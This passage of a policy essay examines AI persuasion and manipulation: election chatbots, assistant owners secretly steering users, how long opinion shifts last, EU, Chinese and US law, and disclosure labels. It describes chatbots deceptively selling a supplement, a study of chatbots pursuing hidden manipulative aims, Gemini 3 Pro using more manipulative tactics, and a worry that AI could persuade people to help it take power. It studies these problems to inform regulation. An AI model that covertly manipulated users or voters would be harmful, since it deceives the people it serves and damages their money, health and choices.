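Campaigns that used chatbots to converse with voters offer a fairer test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes one Democrat in West Virginia, Ace Parsi, who used them to text voters. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. But in one campaign, according to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Nobody has reported whether the voters who replied changed their minds.

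Tadepalli's other example, foreign influence operations, is out of date. He cites OpenAI's first report, from 2024, in which no operation scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. The two highest-rated operations of 2026 spread further, but through invented journalists and local employees, so they aren't clear examples of AI persuading anyone either.

Evidence from India also suggests that the early warnings were exaggerated. Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, examined images that WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh donated to researchers after the 2024 general election. About 1.1% were AI-generated, which is a lower bound, and most of those were harmless greetings, religious pictures and patriotic art. People who wanted to mislead voters had easier methods, such as crudely editing real material.

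### Close contests and the owners of chatbots

One reply to the sceptics is that a small effect can decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. The 2,250 people in the example would have been enough to change that result. But so would a rainy afternoon or a badly designed ballot, and a campaign rarely knows in advance which contests will be that close. AI persuasion could therefore someday change an important result, but this doesn't show that it would do so more often than the many other small influences on elections.

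A more worrying possibility is that the owner of a popular assistant tries to influence its users. A few companies run the assistants most people use, so they don't need to recruit anyone. Suppose half the voters in the imaginary state use the same assistant, and its owner secretly has it argue for one side of the referendum. If the 1-point effect from the stealth experiment held for these 2.5 million people, the owner would win 25,000 of them at almost no cost, eleven times as many as the advertising campaign won.

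This comparison probably overstates the owner's influence, because the researchers measured the 1-point effect before any of it could fade, in people they paid to chat every week. The estimate is also so imprecise that the true figure could be zero or more than 90,000. Velez and colleagues think a company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which users would be more likely to notice. In their experiment, people found the overt chatbot's attempts to persuade them far more obvious.

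Some users would still notice only that the assistant had opinions, and could not tell whether its owner had chosen them. *Import AI 462*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), quotes the researchers who pitted AI against champion debaters. The researchers consider it settled that AI can out-persuade people, and ask instead "on whose behalf" it will do so.

### Do the changes last?

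Most opinions that AI has changed in experiments drift back over weeks or months. In a pilot, Velez and colleagues had participants discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly argued it was good for mental health, or with one that gave both sides. The groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks, when the difference could have been due to chance.

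Repetition can make up for fading, but only up to a point. In the first three weeks after the pilot, about 16% of the effect disappeared each week. Suppose an assistant keeps returning to a subject and adds 0.01 standard deviations every week. The total stops growing when each week's gain equals each week's loss:

ceiling = weekly gain ÷ share lost each week = 0.01 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

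An assistant that argued for years would then have hardly more effect than one that argued for a few months. The stealth experiment is consistent with this. Its weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing, and the effect looked larger among people who had given the chatbot an opportunity to persuade them in the previous day, though those people weren't a random sample. The researchers cancelled a final survey planned for four weeks after the experiment because the stealth effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long even the overt effect lasted.

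It is doubtful that changes in political opinions last, but a brief change of mind can still do harm if it leads to a decision before it fades. A vote counts even if the voter regrets it a week later, and a campaign can save its conversations with voters for the final days. Someone who signs a loan agreement or sends her husband a message ending their marriage can't undo it by changing her mind. A brief change can also have lasting consequences if it alters what a person sees next, as when X's users kept following accounts that its algorithm had shown them.

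### Do rivals cancel each other out?

Both sides in an election can use the same AI models, which have proved persuasive on either side of an argument. If two campaigns each move the same voters by two points in opposite directions, the result does not change.

That requires rivals to reach similar people with similar force, which often doesn't happen. By Tadepalli's figures, one party did nine-tenths of the spending on AI advertisements in 2026. Outside politics there may be no rival. The maker of a sleeping pill can pay to promote it, but nobody makes much money by telling people to get up at the same time every morning. An AI assistant's owner also has no rival in the conversation unless the user asks another assistant.

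The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* doubts that the truth would win an uneven contest, because people have a poor record of changing their minds when the people they trust all believe something. It also doubts that a second AI would reliably expose a persuasive AI's lies, since nobody may have set it up to check them. These are conjectures. In Costello's experiments, truth did have an advantage when GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate information, but a persuader who wants to promote falsehoods won't give it that instruction.

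Even if the effects of opposing campaigns cancelled out exactly, some harm would remain. If each campaign wins two points by misleading people, the election result is unchanged, but voters are worse informed.

### Who bears the harm

Whether chatbots leave people worse off depends on what those people would have heard otherwise, since advertisers, relatives and partisan television would still reach them. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan point out in *Can AI persuade us?* that the same abilities can spread misleading claims or correct them. Nobody has measured the overall balance of harm and benefit, but we can ask who bears each harm and how good the evidence for it is.

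| Harm | Who bears it | Documented in real products or events | Found only in experiments | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | Users | Companion apps that pressure users to stay; Grok's inserted claims | Hidden sales pitches that most buyers didn't notice | People leaving their judgments to assistants |
| Loss of money | Buyers and borrowers | No measured losses from sponsored answers | Models recommending dearer flights and payday loans | Large losses as assistants sell more |
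| Damage to health | Mostly people who are ill or isolated | Chats that confirmed delusions, though the cause is uncertain | Worse choices about imaginary emotional problems | More illness in the population |
| Distorted elections | Voters and candidates | Fake journalists and a forged recording, but no result known to have changed | Shifts in support for candidates | An owner tipping a close contest |
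| Loss of trust in true information | Everyone | Wrong answers about how to vote | More false claims from the most persuasive chatbots | People dismissing real evidence as fake |

Financial harm may grow fastest, because people already ask chatbots what to buy, companies already pay to appear beside the answers, and persuasion has to work only once to make a sale. Evidence about actual losses is missing. Experiments have used free books, imaginary flights and bonuses of about a dollar, and companies that could measure their customers' losses have little reason to publish the results.

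A small average effect can hide serious harm to some people's health. Suppose an assistant seriously worsens the delusions of one user in a thousand, moving their beliefs by three standard deviations, and doesn't affect anyone else. The average effect would be 0.003 standard deviations. The stealth experiment could not have detected this, because its margin of error was more than ten times as large, and its stealth group would have included only one or two of the people harmed. Yet among 100 million users, 100,000 would be harmed. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* makes a related objection to tests that count only successful persuasion. An attempt that seems to fail may still create doubt, or work on vulnerable people whom the testers never recruited. This is a good reason to study such people directly, but it isn't evidence of how many there are. If no study could detect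 a harm, researchers could not tell whether it existed.

People have worried most about elections, although the evidence of harm there is among the weakest. The documented problems are more mundane than mass persuasion. Bode and Groome describe an audit in which chatbots and Google's AI summaries answered questions about when, where and how to vote. Most kinds of answers were accurate 92 to 95% of the time, and accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. A voter who gets the wrong date may lose her vote even if no one tried to persuade her.

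Loss of trust is the hardest harm to measure. According to Bode and Groome, election officials regard trust as their most valuable asset and worry that AI-generated content will erode it. Hinds and colleagues see the main risk in the scale, speed and coordination of AI content rather than in any single message. Seeing many fakes could make people doubt even what is true. Politicians could then dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Chauchard and Garimella warn that exaggerated claims about deepfakes help such politicians, because the excuse works only on people who believe that fakes are widespread. Public warnings about AI persuasion therefore risk reducing trust further.

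Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, worries more about future systems than present ones, and expects AI to surpass the best human persuaders, perhaps soon. It could then spread false beliefs just when people most need good judgment about AI, or entrench preferences they would have abandoned after more thought. In the worst case, an AI system could persuade people to help it take power. Linch acknowledges that current systems have had little visible effect on the world and that industries built on persuasion have not adopted AI unusually fast. A much better persuader would still have to get people to listen, unless it was already the assistant they consulted every day.

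## Laws against manipulative influence

Governments have rarely waited for proof of harm before regulating influence. In 1989 the European Community banned subliminal advertising on television, although nobody had shown that it could increase sales much. Newer laws and proposals cover deceptive websites, addictive feeds and chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. They differ most in what an enforcer has to prove. Some require proof only that a company used a forbidden technique or was likely to mislead people. Others require proof of serious harm, which is hard to show when a chatbot talks someone into a purchase she could afford.

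### Bans on a technique

Article 9 of the European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive still bans subliminal advertising. British rules prohibit broadcasters from trying to influence people's minds without their full awareness, in programmes as well as advertisements.

Britain also regulates hypnosis as entertainment. Under the Hypnotism Act 1952, a stage hypnotist generally needs permission from the local authority and may not hypnotize anyone under 18. Treatment and research are exempt. The Home Office's model licence conditions of 1996 forbid hypnotists to suggest to volunteers that they have lost a body part or to take them back to an earlier age. On television, a hypnotist may not perform straight to camera or deliver the full routine, in case viewers respond.

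Such rules are fairly easy to enforce, since an official can count frames of film or check a licence. But a technique that nobody thought to list remains legal. Rules on subliminal advertising and hypnosis, for example, don't cover a chatbot's written sales pitch.

### Deception and unfair selling

The EU's main law on sales methods is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace it, describes the directive as a general safety net because it covers every kind of trader before, during and after a sale. The directive prohibits misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive practices such as harassment. An authority has to show only that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it changed anyone's behaviour.

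The directive also blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. A trader may not falsely claim that a product cures an illness, lie about how long an offer will last, or pay for promotion in editorial content without making the payment clear. These rules all apply to a company that sells through a chatbot, although none of them mentions AI.

### The two bans in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits two kinds of manipulation by AI systems. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and two days later the Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the article. The guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, points out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* derives five conditions from them for the first ban, Article 5(1)(a):

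1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.
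5. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

The Commission interprets the second condition to cover techniques that exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a situation that makes someone easier to influence. This includes techniques that a person notices but cannot resist. Despite the word "purposefully", a company can break the rule without intending harm. It has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions. False statements that a chatbot generates by mistake are not prohibited deception, provided the company has warned users that they can occur.

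The third condition excludes minor influence and lawful persuasion. An AI system may appeal to people's emotions if it is open about what it is doing and gives accurate information. In one of the Commission's examples, a music service detects its users' moods and picks songs to match, but avoids playing too many depressing ones. The Commission considers this acceptable because it does no significant harm.

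The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It too requires material distortion and significant harm. The Commission's examples include a toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges, and software that targets advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. The article does not list loneliness, grief or exhaustion, though the first ban can still protect people in those situations.

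Breaking either rule can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### A chatbot that earns commission on a supplement

Suppose a wellness company runs a chatbot that earns a 30% commission on a herbal supplement costing €90 a month. The company has told the chatbot to sell the supplement without mentioning the commission. When a woman with insomnia asks for help, the chatbot tells her that every bad night is damaging her heart and that only the supplement works. After two weeks of such conversations, she pays €540 for a six-month supply.

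The first two conditions are easy to meet. The company is using an AI system, and the chatbot deceives her about its independence and exploits her fear. The company might call the claim about her heart an accidental error, but that would not excuse hiding the commission.

The third condition requires evidence that the chatbot impaired her decision and that she would not have bought the supplement otherwise. The company's instructions would help prove its objective. Its sales records might show the effect if few people bought the supplement when the chatbot described it neutrally.

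The case is most likely to fail on the requirement of significant harm. The Commission considers the harm's severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, intensity, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. The verdicts below apply these factors to different versions of the story, none of which a court has considered.

| What happens next | Significant harm? |
|---|---|
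| She returns the unopened supplement for a refund | No |
| She has a good salary and hardly misses the money | Probably not |
| She lives on €1,000 a month and falls behind with her rent | Probably |
| She stops her heart medicine because the chatbot calls the supplement a replacement | Yes |
| 100,000 customers each lose €90 they can afford | Doubtful |

In the last and most troubling version, customers lose €9 million in total. Scale is one of the Commission's factors, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the effect on each individual must still be significant. A company could therefore make a lot of money from many small, manipulative sales without breaking this rule.

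A regulator would have a stronger case if it considered all the customers instead of just one. The ban also covers harm that is reasonably likely, and a chatbot that gives everyone the same pitch will eventually talk to people who are poor or seriously ill. If one customer in a thousand stopped taking an essential medicine, that would be 100 people out of 100,000. The regulator could argue that the system breaks the law even though most customers lost only money they could spare.

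The second ban fits less well unless the woman is poor, elderly or disabled. The Commission gives the closely similar example of a therapy chatbot that exploits the limitations of people with cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. The ban would probably not cover ordinary tiredness.

Consumer law is much easier to apply here. The company concealed a payment that would matter to an average customer, and it may also have made a false claim about curing an illness. EU food law also forbids sellers to claim that a food supplement treats a disease. Unlike the AI Act, none of these rules requires significant harm, so the 2005 directive protects the woman better.

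Slow damage to mental health is harder for the law to address. *Manipulation and the AI Act* accepts that the Act covers cumulative harm, but argues that it is unlikely to prevent a chatbot from worsening a user's emotional state over months of conversation. Each exchange may look insignificant, and consumer law is little help if nobody has sold the user anything.

No authority appears to have announced a fine under either ban. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, which would leave both bans unchanged. The package was still under deliberation in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

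### Platforms and political advertisements

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A breach does not require significant harm. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified identity. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had broken other parts of the Act through features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

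But Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, so an ordinary shop's website or a standalone chatbot may fall outside it. It also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection law already covers, so it doesn't apply to many manipulative sales practices.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label and disclose who paid for them and whether they target a particular group. Online advertisers may target people only with personal data they collected from those people with explicit consent to its use for political advertising, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. In the three months before an election or referendum, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertisements. Meta and Google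 responded by no longer selling political advertisements in the EU.

These rules suit a campaign that buys advertising space from someone else. The regulation also covers some in-house activity designed to influence voters. It might therefore apply if the owner of a popular AI assistant secretly instructed it to favour one side, but enforcers would first have to discover the instruction.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

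On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2005 directive. It would apply to any trader who targets consumers in the EU, online or offline, and would take effect 12 months after becoming law. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it.

Article 10 would ban all traders from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that the article borrows its wording from the Digital Services Act but closes both gaps. A chatbot company would therefore have to comply even if it isn't an online platform.

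The proposal also bans ten dark patterns outright. They include false claims of low stock, boxes ticked in advance, fake notifications and repeated requests to reconsider a refusal. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech article on the proposal, another is presenting refusal as the wrong choice. This ban might cover the screen in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment that made people declare they did not want to protect their data. The ten patterns belong to a blacklist of 62 practices, to which the Commission could add new dark patterns without asking Parliament to pass another law.

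Article 17 covers addictive features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for using an app every day and certain interactions with AI. Companies would have to let users switch these features off. The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service can count as a commercial decision. This matters for companion apps, because a company whose chatbot urges users to stay may earn money from their attention without selling them anything.

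Articles 26 and 27 cover software that makes contracts for consumers. Consumers first using such an agent would have to choose whether to approve every purchase, only certain kinds, or none. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose work the Commission drew on, considers this the most innovative part of the proposal. A duty to provide information should prevent agents from becoming "double agents" that work for a seller while appearing to work for the buyer. The rules would cover an assistant that orders the supplement, even if the woman approves the order, but probably not one that only recommends it.

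The Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the most serious cross-border cases. It estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of losses to consumers each year, including the value of their time. That is about €30 per person in the EU.

The Commission left out a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, although the preferred option in its own impact assessment included one. Article 12 instead bans advertisements based on profiling if they target people the trader knows to be minors or use legally sensitive data, such as information about health. A company could not use a record of the woman's insomnia to target her, but it might still use information that she was lonely or short of money, since neither is automatically sensitive data. The general rules on unfairness would still apply, but an authority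 would have to show that the particular practice was unfair.

### Too many rules or too few

Technology companies opposed the Digital Fairness Act before the Commission had published a text. Apple, Google and TikTok argued that existing law already dealt with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The trade association CCIA Europe has since made the same objection in detail. It complains that several authorities would police the same practices under different laws (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). It also fears that a ban on repeated prompts would prohibit useful reminders, such as messages urging people to secure their accounts.

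CCIA's best point is that the proposal's rule on vulnerability might make companies feel obliged to watch their customers for signs of addiction or debt. People would count as vulnerable if some misfortune or circumstance is serious enough to impair their judgment, and traders would be expected to foresee this where they reasonably can. The articles on personalized advertising and pricing state that traders need not collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable. Parliament could reduce the uncertainty further by extending that statement to the general rule.

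Critics on the other side think the proposal leaves too much to users. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, compares the off switch for addictive features to cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people came to resent the privacy rules behind them. The Commission had considered turning these features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting companies' business. In its public consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to stay off until users turned them on, though people who answer consultations are not a random sample.

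Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the decision a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen replied that many adults want these features and should have a choice.

Freedom of choice is a good reason to allow autoplay but a weak reason to have it on by default, because people who like it could turn it on. People tend to keep default settings. X already offers a chronological feed, for example, but only about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier's experiment were using it beforehand. An off switch will mostly help people who already know they have a problem and look for the switch.

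Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argued before the proposal that manipulative design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If so, banning ten patterns will encourage companies to invent new ones. The proposal addresses this by giving the Commission power to update the list and by banning designs that circumvent the rules. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the updating power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, since dishonest traders can invent new tricks offline too.

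### China's rules on human-like AI

China has gone further than the EU on emotional manipulation. Rules in force since 15 July 2026 apply to services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The rules exempt customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Companies must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, respond to signs of dependence and intervene when someone is in extreme distress. Users may copy or delete their chat histories.

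*人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists six prohibited activities. One is flattering users excessively or encouraging emotional dependence in ways that damage their real relationships. Another is using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests. The second would cover the supplement chatbot if the company offered it as a companion and its appeals to fear led the woman to waste her money. The wording doesn't require the harm to be significant.

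The rules also show how a government can use the same law to protect people and to control them. The first item on the list prohibits content that endangers national security or encourages people to overthrow the socialist system, which limits how freely a companion can help users criticize the state. To detect distress and dependence, companies also have to monitor intimate conversations, and in serious cases they could alert a contact the user has named.

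Nobody has yet published good evidence on whether the rules reduce dependence. Officials will have to decide what counts as excessive flattery, and Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said regulators still needed more detailed measures and standards.

### American law and the trials over addictive design

The United States has no general federal law against manipulation by AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The supplement company would probably be liable for deception, since it hid its commission and made health claims without evidence. The FTC would find it harder to act against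 a companion that pleads with someone to stay for another minute, because an extra minute is hardly a substantial injury.

The FTC has already used these powers against dark patterns. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. That September the FTC also opened an inquiry in which it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and earn money from companion chatbots, though it did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

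Several states have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. California's, in force since January 2026, adds a reminder to take a break every three hours for users the company knows to be minors, and lets injured people sue. Neither law bans chatbot messages that plead with an adult not to end a conversation.

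Courts have begun to hold social media companies responsible for the design of their products. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

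The same week, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was mainly about misleading the public over children's safety, so it is less relevant to addictive design. Meta and YouTube disputed the verdicts against them. Jury verdicts don't bind other courts, but thousands of similar claims gave both companies a reason to take the verdicts seriously.

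### Is "manipulation" too vague to ban?

People need to know what a law forbids before they can obey it. Philosophers disagree about whether a guilt-laden charity letter is manipulative, so a company's lawyers may reasonably ask how a judge will decide. The EU's tests add other uncertain terms, such as "appreciably impair" and "significant harm". In response, a cautious company might stop its chatbot from saying anything emotional, even to someone who needs comfort.

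Vague terms are common in law, however. Courts have long worked with "negligence" and "unfair" and have made them clearer case by case. English judges were also setting aside gifts and contracts for "undue influence" long before advertising became a concern, and they did so without a complete theory of manipulation. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious order and given nearly all her property to its superior. The court accepted that the relationship made her gifts suspect, but she lost because she had waited too long to claim them back.

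A list of banned practices offers more certainty than a general rule but is easier to evade. A law can combine the two, as the Digital Fairness Act would, so that the general rule covers new practices. It is fairer to reserve the largest fines for listed practices, or for companies that continue after a warning.

### Free speech and freedom of thought

Persuading people is one of the main purposes of free speech. A government that could punish speech for influencing people in the wrong way might first punish fraudulent chatbots and later its critics. This objection to laws against manipulation is strongest in politics, where officials have a stake in who wins.

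American courts protect political speech most strongly. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material because it violated the First Amendment. Commercial speech gets less protection, and misleading advertisements get none, so a law requiring the supplement chatbot to disclose its commission would probably survive a First Amendment challenge.

Courts have not settled how far free speech protects feeds and chatbots. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts by its own editorial standards. It left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In 2025, a judge in a case over the suicide of a 14-year-old Character.AI user declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court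 decided the question.

One reply is that most of the rules discussed here don't forbid opinions. A company that has to disclose a commission can still argue for its supplement, and a platform that has to offer a way to stop autoplay can still publish every post. Limits on how many claims a chatbot may make or how persuasive it may be would interfere with speech much more.

Another reply is that laws against manipulation protect the listener's freedom of thought, which makes freedom of expression worth having. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects both freedoms. It allows governments to restrict expression for certain reasons, but never the freedom to hold a thought. Ahmed Shaheed, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, argued in 2021 that freedom of thought includes the right not to reveal one's thoughts, not to be punished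 for them and not to have them impermissibly altered.

The word "impermissibly" is hard to interpret. Because the right is absolute, a court can't excuse a violation by pointing to its benefits. If every non-rational influence violated the right, playing cheerful music in a supermarket would be a human rights abuse. The right therefore has to cover only severe interference, such as forced indoctrination or drugging, and an advertisement that moves opinion by a twentieth of a point probably doesn't qualify. Human rights treaties also primarily bind governments, so the right is more useful as a reason to pass laws than as a ground for suing a chatbot company.

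Freedom of thought also limits what governments may do to prevent manipulation. A law that requires companies to infer users' emotions from private conversations threatens users' freedom to keep their thoughts to themselves. A health ministry that used a covertly persuasive chatbot would raise the same problem as a company using one to sell products, even if the ministry's advice was good.

### Proving that the influence caused the harm

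Someone who buys a supplement after talking to a chatbot might have bought it anyway. The sponsored-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows how serious this problem can be. The share choosing a sponsored book was 26.8% after neutral descriptions and 40.7% after concealed persuasion. If the persuasion put nobody off, the proportion of that 40.7% who chose the book because of it was

(40.7 − 26.8) ÷ 40.7 = 34%

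A civil court usually requires a claim to be more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. A buyer whose only evidence was this figure would therefore lose, although the chatbot certainly changed many people's choices. When the chatbot persuaded without hiding its methods, 61% chose a sponsored book, and the same calculation gives a probability of 56%. A rule that relied on such figures would favour a company that concealed its sales pitch.

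Harm to health is even harder to trace to social media, because teenagers who are already unhappy may use it more. The Los Angeles jury only had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in one woman's harm, a standard that allows for other causes. Another jury could reach a different verdict on similar evidence.

Laws can make manipulation easier to prove by using a practice's likely effect on people in general as the test, as the 2005 directive and the AI Act both do, instead of its actual effect on one person. Courts can also shift the burden of proof. In English cases of undue influence, if someone relied on another person's advice and then made a gift or deal that calls for explanation, the adviser has to show that the person they advised acted freely. Lawmakers could apply a similar presumption to an AI assistant that recommends an expensive product and hides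 a commission.

Companies often hold the best evidence of how their interfaces influence customers, because they routinely run randomized experiments on them. A regulator with access to the results could compare, for example, how many people bought a supplement from a neutral chatbot and how many bought it from one instructed to sell it. The regulator could use that comparison to calculate a fine, even without knowing which customers the chatbot had persuaded.

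## Labels, model safeguards and user defences

Proving in court that a chatbot manipulated someone is slow and difficult, so companies and researchers have also tried remedies other than bans. An operator can label what its chatbot is doing, a developer can test a model before releasing it, and the woman with insomnia can learn to question the answers she gets. Some of these remedies have worked very well in experiments, but often under conditions that would not hold if a chatbot's owner wanted to mislead people.

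### What a label tells people

The simplest label says that the speaker is an AI. Several laws already require it, and it helps stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a human friend, but it doesn't seem to make them harder to persuade. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They labelled some arguments as written by an AI, some as written by a human expert, and left the rest unlabelled. Most people believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the arguments changed their views. An AI label could help the persuader, since people in Tomaino's experiments argued back less when they knew they were talking to a machine.

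A label can also disclose that someone has paid for the advice. "Sponsored" labels had little effect on which books people chose in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, perhaps because people don't know how much to discount advice from a paid source. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of jars of coins, with advice from others who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Likewise, even if a label discloses that the manufacturer paid, the woman can't tell what the chatbot would have recommended without the payment.

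### Exposing tactics during a conversation

A more ambitious label names a manipulative tactic as the chatbot uses it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026) describes a test of such labels by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT. They asked 488 Americans to rate how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and then to choose one of the topics they had rated low. Participants then sent seven to ten messages to a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

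The researchers randomly assigned 238 of these people to use an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People who clicked on a reply saw the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve.

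People without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those with the warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less (95% confidence interval for the difference, 7.9 to 16.3 points). They also rated the chatbot's intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. But they offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages and questioned its motives in fewer than 5%.

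This is a large effect, but the interface read the tactic and the motive from a plan the chatbot made before writing each reply, and such plans would rarely be available in ordinary use. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and a language model agreed with them little more than chance would predict. A company that secretly steers its customers won't share its chatbot's plans. A developer that supplies the model to other companies could run such an interface more easily, because it can see the instructions those companies give the model.

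The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether warnings would put people off good advice too. The researchers didn't test whether people start to ignore the tags after a few weeks, as computer users often do with security warnings. They also worry that the interface could become a "protective honeypot" that reassures people it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would do better to leave.

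### What developers test and promise

Developers can test a model for manipulation before releasing it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study in which 610 people in Britain either talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them or read flashcards on the same topic. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was instructed to persuade. Both models were more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other. With a few hundred people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

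The company released the model because its rules depend mainly on how much a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour, and the results were well below the level that would trigger a closer review. In response to the increase in manipulative tactics, the company promised only to keep monitoring them and to explore further safeguards.

Those rules are in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. The framework sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The changes must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

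If a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind commits to releasing it only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. That body must consider a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough to release. The company also recommends stronger protection against model theft. However, it may take into account that rival models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, since releasing one more would then add little risk. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the update an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

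The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds some outside scrutiny. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The provisions on manipulation mainly address models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

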